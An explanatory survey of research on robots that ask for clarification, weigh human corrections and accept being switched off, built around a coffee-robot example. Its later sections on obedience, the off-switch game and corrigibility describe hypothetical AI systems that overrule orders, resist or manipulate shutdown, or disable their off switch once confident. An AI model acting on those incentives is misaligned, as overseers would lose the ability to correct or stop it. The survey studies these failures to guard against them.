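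Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and there is a phone beside the short route. If the model gives 0.6 to the detour and 0.3 to the short route, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot takes the detour without asking.

The method does not need accurate scores. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot still chose the right plan often enough, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

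With KnowNo, a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes succeeded 74% of the time, against a target of 75%. Without help it succeeded 38% of the time. KnowNo needed help on 58% of steps, while a simpler way of building the sets needed help on 72% for about the same success rate.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the 400 examples, the person answers correctly, the description includes every relevant object, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses. The last condition was not met in an office kitchen, where a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, against a target of 85%.

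The guarantee also covers only average accuracy across trips. A robot that is right on 85% of trips may make all its mistakes on the trips with a phone, and the method counts getting the phone wet and taking an unnecessary detour as the same kind of error.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two related methods on 800 examples from a collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with a clear version. The methods typically asked for help either always or never, whether or not the task was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" worked better in most comparisons. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small versions of Llama, so newer ones may do better.

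Ivanova and colleagues also separate the tasks by whether a robot should ask the user. It should ask which of two mugs the user wants, because that is a matter of taste, but it shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The phone beside the laptop is hard to classify because most owners would find the question silly, but an owner whose phone is in a waterproof case would welcome it.

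### A robot that names what it is unsure of

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also use them to work out what to ask. Merker and colleagues' method looks for variation in the demonstrations, such as when a person concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances.

Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup never tilts by more than two degrees, while its distance from the laptop is 10, 45, 20, 60 and 30 centimetres. The person was evidently controlling the tilt but not the distance. To decide how much variation counts as a lot, the researchers simulate demonstrators who care about different combinations of features. They record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator is attending to it and when not. The program then considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one:

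P(set | variation) ∝ P(variation | set) × P(set)

The last term comes from a language model, GPT-5.2, which judges which features a typical person would care about.

A person's demonstrations may vary in a feature because they don't care about it or because they weren't paying attention to it. The robot then names the feature, using a fixed template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It treats the new demonstrations as reliable evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the rest, and does the opposite with the old ones.

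In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. It then received up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the features it had identified worked better than asking about random ones, though the size of the advantage varied when two features were neglected.

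Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each of them tried three conditions:

- Unguided: the robot asked for demonstrations and gave no other information.
- Rollout: the robot first carried out the path that it currently rated best.
- Explanation: the robot named the feature it was unsure of.

Merker and colleagues hypothesized that explanations would lead to better rewards, reduce mental workload, and be the condition people liked most. The first row of the table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's paths, on a scale where a change of 1 covers the whole range from worst to best.

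| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The data supported only the first hypothesis. Neither the differences in workload nor those in preference were significant. Some people who preferred the rollout said that repairing a path they had just seen was easier than responding to a description of the robot's confusion.

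The first result is a small improvement, and it depends on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations may not have made the demonstrations much better, but they did tell the robot what people were focusing on, which is the information that justifies the weighting. After a rollout, people often misidentified what the robot had got wrong, so a robot that assumed they had found the right feature would often have been mistaken.

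The study also didn't test with real people whether the robot could find its own gaps, because the researchers chose the missing feature and the explanation always named it correctly.

People understood the explanation about the laptop in two opposite ways. Some thought the robot needed to see a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than they had before. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

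The instructions were also broader than any rule the robot could have learned from demonstrations. The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from "electronics", but the robot's feature measured only its distance from the laptop. A robot with a perfect score in the study might therefore still have carried coffee close to a phone.

This robot accepts only demonstrations in reply to its statement of uncertainty. A verbal reply such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would be useful because it would immediately show that the person cares about the feature. Merker and colleagues propose an extension in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters at all.

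### Explaining the reward itself

A robot can also report what its reward depends on and let a person judge the reasoning. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car. In all its training data, drivers stop for people crossing the road with dogs. The car could have learned to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs separately, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

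The person, called the tester, picks a familiar situation and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car reports the reward and each feature's contribution to it. If "person with dogs" contributed a lot and "dogs" almost nothing, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, even though no dog appears alone in the data.

If the tester rejects the explanation, the car presents a second one, based on another reward function that also fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The program then rules out every reward function that conflicts with the tester's choices and explains the most probable remaining function. This repeats until the tester approves.

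This check can find a fault without a new scene. For example, the explanation for the corrected trip past the laptop might read "laptop: −1, other electronics: 0", and an owner who understood it could object at once.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each choice between two explanations should rule out half of the remaining possibilities on average. Seven choices would then leave less than 1%. Mahmud and colleagues derive this by assuming that the explanations are random, and note that real ones may not be. In their experiments, accuracy stopped improving at about 64 choices for rewards of this type, which is a lot to ask of someone with a simple request.

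In tests across five simulated settings, the form of the explanation made a large difference. In the setting with dogs, the best possible average score was −2.00, and a car that learned only from ranked examples of driving scored −4.19. Explanations that gave both the size and the direction of each feature's influence raised this to −2.01. Leaving out the direction lowered it to −15.6, because the tester could confirm that dogs mattered but not whether the car should avoid them. Similarly, an owner who approves the explanation "this robot pays attention to your laptop" confirms that the laptop matters but not whether the robot should avoid it.

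The experiments assume that the tester is competent and always right, and they include no user study. They show how much a robot can learn from correct judgements of its explanations, but not how often an ordinary owner would judge correctly.

### Choosing the form of the answer

A robot can ask for the same information in several forms, some of which take the person more work than others. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot chooses among seven forms. It can ask the person to approve an action, compare two actions, correct the robot as it moves, or demonstrate a safe action. For approvals and corrections, it can also ask how bad the mistake was. In the seventh form, the robot tracks where the person is looking, so the person doesn't need to give a deliberate answer.

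The robot first groups similar situations and asks for feedback more often in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then scores each form of feedback. A form scores well if the person is likely to reply, if replying takes little effort, and if the robot's predictions closely matched the feedback after it last used that form. Forms that the robot has rarely tried get a bonus, so that it doesn't settle on one too soon.

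In four simulated tasks, such as crossing a room without breaking vases, this approach did as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required constant supervision. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better than the reverse order when the robot was pushing a box, but worse in the room with vases.

A yes-or-no approval of a path past the phone would be enough for the coffee robot to separate "laptop" from "electronics". It wouldn't show that a wet phone is less serious than a ruined laptop, so the robot would need the version that asks how bad the mistake is. Like Mahmud and colleagues, Anand and Saisubramanian assume the feedback is accurate. They also assume the robot already knows how likely the person is to answer in each form and how much effort each form takes.

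### Tired owners, easy approval and missing possibilities

People get tired of answering questions, and these systems can ask many. In the experiment with toy food, KnowNo needed help at least once in 92% of trials. According to research that Ivanova and colleagues cite, requests for clarification make up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. Dong and colleagues include the user's effort in their calculation, but they chose its weight themselves instead of measuring how annoyed people become.

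Some of this burden is avoidable. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off, which reduces how often the robot needs help. Timing also matters, since earlier studies cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that a badly timed interruption affects how well people do their tasks and how long they take to recover. The coffee robot could ask about the phone while the owner is filling the cup. Remembering the answer probably helps most, because the robot then doesn't have to ask again every morning.

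An owner who is tired of questions may approve whatever the robot proposes. Suppose the robot gives "electronics" a probability of 50% and announces, "I'll keep drinks away from electronics." A careful owner might approve this 95% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong, so approval should raise the probability to about 90%. If the owner is half-listening and would approve a wrong statement 60% of the time, approval should raise the probability only to about 61%, and a robot that assumes the owner is careful will be far too confident.

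Plain language can still be misunderstood, as with the two interpretations of "distance to the laptop". A simulated trip past a phone is harder to misunderstand, because the owner only has to judge whether they would mind it. It is also a better test than a rollout on the original table, where the fault may not be visible.

The hardest mistakes to find are about things the robot has never considered. Suppose a handwritten letter is lying under the laptop, and every interpretation in the robot's list concerns electronics. No answer about the letter can change the robot's calculation, so it estimates that asking about the letter has no value. Merker and colleagues' method can miss possibilities in a similar way, because they prompt the language model to mark a feature as irrelevant if it is unclear whether the feature matters, and the robot then never asks about it.

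KnowNo's option E is a partial remedy because it lets the person supply an action that isn't on the list. But the person can do this only if the robot asks, and the robot won't ask when its model is confident in the wrong option.

The robot could instead ask an open question, such as "Is there anything else here I should keep the coffee away from?" *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) criticises language models for falling back on safe, generic questions that provide little information. This criticism is fair when the robot already has two specific readings to choose between, but if the right reading is missing from its list, a generic question may be the only one that gets the owner to mention the letter.

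## Whether a correction should be obeyed, doubted or tested

A robot can understand a correction and still make a mistake by following it, because the user may misremember where the salt is, or say "left" and mean "right". Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Knowing When to Yield* that studies of spoken corrections mostly test whether a robot can use a correction, and usually not whether it should trust one. Robots that rely on language models have an extra reason for caution, because these models can go along with a user's false statement, which researchers call sycophancy.

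The right response depends on what the correction is about. "The salt is in the cabinet" is a claim about the world, and the robot can test it by opening the cabinet. "I don't want it near my laptop" reports a wish, which the robot can't look up and the speaker knows better than anyone else.

Speakers can be wrong about their wishes or express them badly. A wish can also rest on a mistaken belief. If the owner says, "Keep that off my desk, the lid is loose," the robot can check the lid. If the lid is tight, the owner may no longer mind, but the robot should report what it found and let the owner decide.

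"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" almost entirely expresses a preference. It assumes only one fact, that a laptop is where coffee could spill on it, and the robot can check this with its camera.

### Looking in the cabinet

Cheng and colleagues' program, GAVA, handles factual corrections. It can accept the claim, reject it, ask the speaker or inspect, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose that accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one each carry a loss of 1. Accepting then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and rejecting has an expected loss of p. The expected loss of asking is a fixed amount plus the expected loss from missing or wrong replies. If a look will settle the question, the expected loss of inspecting is the loss assigned to the trip.

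In the paper's worked example, the task is to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The program has no evidence either way, so p is 0.5.

| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Accept | 0.50 |
| Reject | 0.50 |
| Ask | 0.25 |
| Inspect | 0.10 |

GAVA inspects cabinet 2 to check the claim that the saltshaker is there. The cabinet is closed, so the program opens it to see the contents and finds a glass bottle and a plate. It then rejects the claim, which is safe because the simulator lists everything in an open container. It draws no conclusion about the other cabinets, since the saltshaker's absence from cabinet 2 is no evidence about them.

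The expected loss of 0.25 from asking holds only if the speaker always answers and is always right. If the speaker gives a usable reply 70% of the time and 90% of those replies are right, the loss rises to 0.47, barely better than guessing. If those rates are 45% and 80%, the loss is about 0.62, and the robot would do better to guess.

With the costs in the table, inspecting is the best response only when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a robot that is 95% sure the salt is in the cabinet should accept the claim without looking. That changes if a mistake would do much more harm. Suppose the owner says, "That cup's empty, take it over the laptop," and the robot is again 95% sure the claim is true. If wrongly accepting the claim costs 20, the expected loss from accepting it is 1.0, and the robot should look in the cup.

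### What the GAVA experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested the program on household tasks in ALFWorld. They paired each true claim about an object's location with a false one that named another place the robot could reach. They set a penalty of 1 for each action, 1.75 for each question, and 6 for wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

One version of GAVA always started from p = 0.5. Another estimated p from how often each kind of object had turned up in each place in the training tasks. On 340 scenarios, the version that estimated p had a total cost per scenario 0.42 lower than the one that started from 0.5, and 0.49 lower than a program that inspected whenever it could. The version that estimated p made four wrong decisions. The researchers then settled the method and analysis before running 308 more scenarios. Its total cost was 0.52 and 0.58 lower in these, and it again made four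 wrong decisions.

They also used the second set to test which parts of the program mattered. A program that had the same estimates but could only accept or reject made 32 wrong decisions. The comparison with a program that could also ask, but not inspect, was inconclusive. GAVA's cost was 0.21 lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher. Inspecting had made a large difference when the programs had no estimates, so it may help mostly when a robot has no information about where things usually are.

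Every method completed every task, even when it acted on false claims, because a robot that looked in the wrong cabinet could try the next one. The experiments therefore measure wasted effort and penalties set by the researchers, and include no irreversible damage such as a ruined laptop. No people took part; the speakers were programs, and GAVA received each claim already reduced to an object and a place. The simulator's lists were also complete and correct, whereas a real robot might overlook a saltshaker at the back of a dark shelf.

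### When a robot should overrule an order

GAVA cannot directly observe what a person wants. The robot has only indirect evidence, including the person's earlier remarks and choices, so the question is how much weight to give a new correction relative to that evidence.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two kinds of robot. One carries out every order. The other treats each order as evidence about the person's reward weights, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and then takes the action that looks best under its estimate. They define the advantage of the second robot as

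advantage = average of (reward of the action it takes − reward of the action ordered)

Both rewards are the person's own. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero by definition, so it can't do better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot never has a negative expected advantage if its model of the person is correct and it acts on its average estimate of the weights. They also prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person never gives a wrong order.

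In the laptop and phone example, suppose the robot doesn't know whether its owner minds coffee near the phone. On Monday the owner orders the detour, and on Tuesday the owner orders the short route, with the phone in the same place. If the owner's preferences haven't changed, one of the orders must be a mistake. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the phone matters, and it should take the detour whenever that probability is above 40%.

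| How reliable the robot assumes the owner is | Probability after Monday | After Tuesday | What the robot does on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier example | 62% | 49% | Takes the detour, against orders |
| Five times as sensitive to differences in reward | 89% | 30% | Takes the short route, as ordered |

The first robot overrules its owner based on a single earlier order because it assumes that people often say the wrong thing. If that assumption is wrong, the robot is wrong to disobey. Milli and colleagues found that a simple method avoids this particular problem. If a robot picks the weights that best explain the orders, without starting from prior probabilities, it takes the same actions however reliable it assumes the person to be.

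The model also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. If the owner bought a waterproof case on Monday evening, for example, both orders were right and the first robot is ignoring good information.

### A wrong model of the person

The result depends on the robot having the right features. Suppose it measures only route length and can choose between routes of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 metres. The owner, thinking of the laptop, orders the middle one. A negative weight on length makes the shortest route best, and a positive weight makes the longest best. No weight makes the middle route best, so the robot will never take it, however often the owner repeats the order.

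In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few. FLEX deletes irrelevant features, which is compatible with this advice if the robot keeps them while deciding whether to obey and removes them only when it generalises.

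Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that often fails, as it would with the 1.4-metre route, should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

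The test can miss a wrong explanation that happens to fit, as the laptop did in Bobu and colleagues' experiment. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### The off-switch game

Switching a machine off is a blunt way to correct it. A machine with a fixed goal, such as delivering coffee, usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can go ahead without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

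Suppose the robot is considering the short route past the laptop. The route is worth 2 to the owner if nothing spills and −3 if the laptop gets wet, while switching off is worth 0. An owner who never makes mistakes stops the robot only when the laptop would get wet. The error rate in the table is the chance that the owner makes the wrong choice, whether by stopping the robot when nothing would spill or by letting it continue when the laptop would get wet.

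| Robot's confidence that the route is safe | Owner's error rate | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.60 | Wait |
| 80% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.38 | Wait |
| 80% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.94 | Go ahead |
| 99% | 0% | 1.95 | 1.98 | Wait |
| 99% | 10% | 1.95 | 1.78 | Go ahead |

With an owner who never makes mistakes, waiting can't do any harm. With a fallible owner, the robot waits only if it is unsure enough for the owner's decision to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

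incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here s measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action when it becomes slightly better, and P(override) is the chance that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which is zero if the robot is already certain of the action's value or if the person's choices are unrelated to it. The last term is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random.

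A robot should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Making a robot as unsure as possible would make it more deferential but less useful, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't choose anything worthwhile to propose.

Later papers narrow the result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the robot and the person have different information, the robot may avoid being switched off even if the person is perfectly rational. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an uncertain system might not defer because it may place no value on learning, or may not be certain to learn what people prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off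 switch enabled only if it has some uncertainty. A learner that keeps only its best estimate of the weights doesn't meet that condition.

The owner's "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would count as strong evidence in both models. A robot that was 80% sure of its route would have strong reason to stop, but one that was 99% sure and had often heard its owner shout needlessly might continue.

### Acceptance as a separate requirement

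In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) want to rule out that last possibility. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it should tolerate being altered or switched off, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and ensure that any new systems it builds also meet these requirements.

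They had already argued that uncertainty about the goal isn't enough. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, assuming they can express dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The system is unsure how to satisfy people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its instructions don't allow for "inner satisfaction" being the wrong goal.

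Soares and colleagues look for a reward function that gives a system no reason to resist correction, and show how hard it is to write one. They prefer this to restraining a system that has a reason to resist, an approach they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Suppose a coffee robot expects a reward of 10 for a delivery, and its designer adds a reward for stopping when told to. If the added reward is 2, the robot does better by preventing the owner from telling it to stop. If it is 20, the robot does better by provoking the owner, and could swing the cup towards the laptop until somebody shouts. The obvious solution is to make the two outcomes equal:

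reward if stopped = stopping reward + (expected reward if not stopped − expected stopping reward)

A robot with this reward generally gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely, but Soares and colleagues found two faults in it. One is that the robot has a reason to get itself stopped whenever things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own stop button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected reward if not stopped is then 10, and the formula also gives the robot 10 when it is stopped after tails.

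The other fault is that the robot has no incentive to make the machines it builds or programs stop when the button is pressed. If it writes the software for construction equipment, it won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the equipment stops, because the formula compensates it for the consequences. Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates, and notes that the off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to serve a person's interests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate reward functions in an adapted version of the off-switch game.

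### When the robot has learned enough

The other main objection to relying on uncertainty is that uncertainty runs out. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, and presents it as a reply to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the obedience paper and the off-switch paper. The argument goes roughly as follows:

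1. An uncertain system defers because a person's decision can tell it something it doesn't know.
2. The system also learns from everything else it observes, so it has less and less to learn from each correction.
3. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it will act on its own estimate, even if people object.
4. If its way of learning is faulty, that estimate can be wrong, and the system will be just as confident in it.
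5. Therefore, uncertainty protects people least when the system has finished learning the wrong thing.

The table for the off-switch game shows the third step. With a 10% error rate, the robot waits when it is 80% sure and goes ahead when it is 99% sure, whether or not the extra confidence is justified. The effect can also begin early, because a system that expects to understand people better later has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can use what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

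*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. Similarly, a household robot might be unsure how much room to leave between a cup and a laptop but certain that only electronics matter. If the owner says "Not there!" to protect a handwritten letter on the desk, the robot may conclude that it should leave a little more room around the laptop.

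A defender of the uncertain robot can reply that the first three steps describe success. If the robot has correctly learned what its owner wants, stopping it would be a mistake by the owner's own standards. Only the fourth step describes a failure, and a faulty learning method would cause trouble in any design.

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people install an off switch for the case where everything else has failed. He uses a small game to show the effect of one programming error. In half of all cases, a certain action would mean a loss of 50 for the person. There is also an independent 10% chance that the programmers have reversed the sign of that term in the robot's reward. In the 5% of cases where both happen, the robot takes the harmful action whatever the person says, because its faulty reward favours that action on any evidence. These cases produce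 an expected loss of 2.5, and the person can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so the person loses on average.

A shutdown order doesn't help if the robot treats it as one more piece of evidence. When Carey programmed the robot to obey shutdown orders automatically, the person could achieve an average gain of 0.9. But the losses returned when the robot could take a route where nobody had a chance to stop it.

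### Where the two positions part

The case for treating a correction as evidence has these premises:

1. The system's aim is to give people what they want, and it is partly unsure what that is.
2. People's corrections usually reflect what they want, though people make mistakes.
3. A system that weighs corrections correctly against its other evidence does at least as well as one that always obeys.
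4. Therefore, it should follow a correction when all the evidence together favours doing so.

The case for securing acceptance separately runs differently:

1. Designers will probably make some mistake in the goal, or in the way the system learns it.
2. The system evaluates corrections by that same goal or way of learning.
3. The mistake can therefore lead it to reject the very correction that would repair it.
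4. Therefore, its acceptance of correction must not depend on its own conclusions about what people want.

The two sides can accept each other's mathematics. Milli and colleagues prove their theorem for a robot whose model is right and then show how it fails when the model is wrong. Carey agrees that the off-switch theorems hold if the system's prior beliefs and reward function contain no errors. They disagree about whether anyone can trust the system's own doubt about its reading, which the first argument assumes with the word "correctly". A robot that is appropriately unsure will defer about as often as it should, but one with a wrong reading may also be wrong about its uncertainty, and every calculation in the off-switch game starts from that uncertainty.

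Carey proposes relying on as little as possible, because engineers can check one small piece of code that stops the robot more thoroughly than they can check its entire set of beliefs about people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes another idea to Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might make accepting correction a stable habit. This would work only if the habit carried over to situations unlike those in training.

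The evidence on both sides consists of proofs and small simulations, and none of these studies of obedience and shutdown tested a household robot with real people. For the coffee robot, though, the consequences suggest that it should stop first and work out the reason afterwards, because obeying a mistaken "Stop!" delays a cup of coffee, while ignoring a justified one can ruin a laptop. It can treat the shout as evidence when it plans the next trip. If it gets an unexpected order to carry coffee over the keyboard, it should ask about it before obeying.

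Even a stop command has to be designed so that obeying it is safe. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system in charge of heavy machinery should let go of the controls as soon as someone presses the stop button, since this could endanger people nearby. Similarly, a robot arm holding a full cup above a laptop could spill it by cutting its motors, so "stop" may have to mean moving the cup away from the laptop and setting it down.
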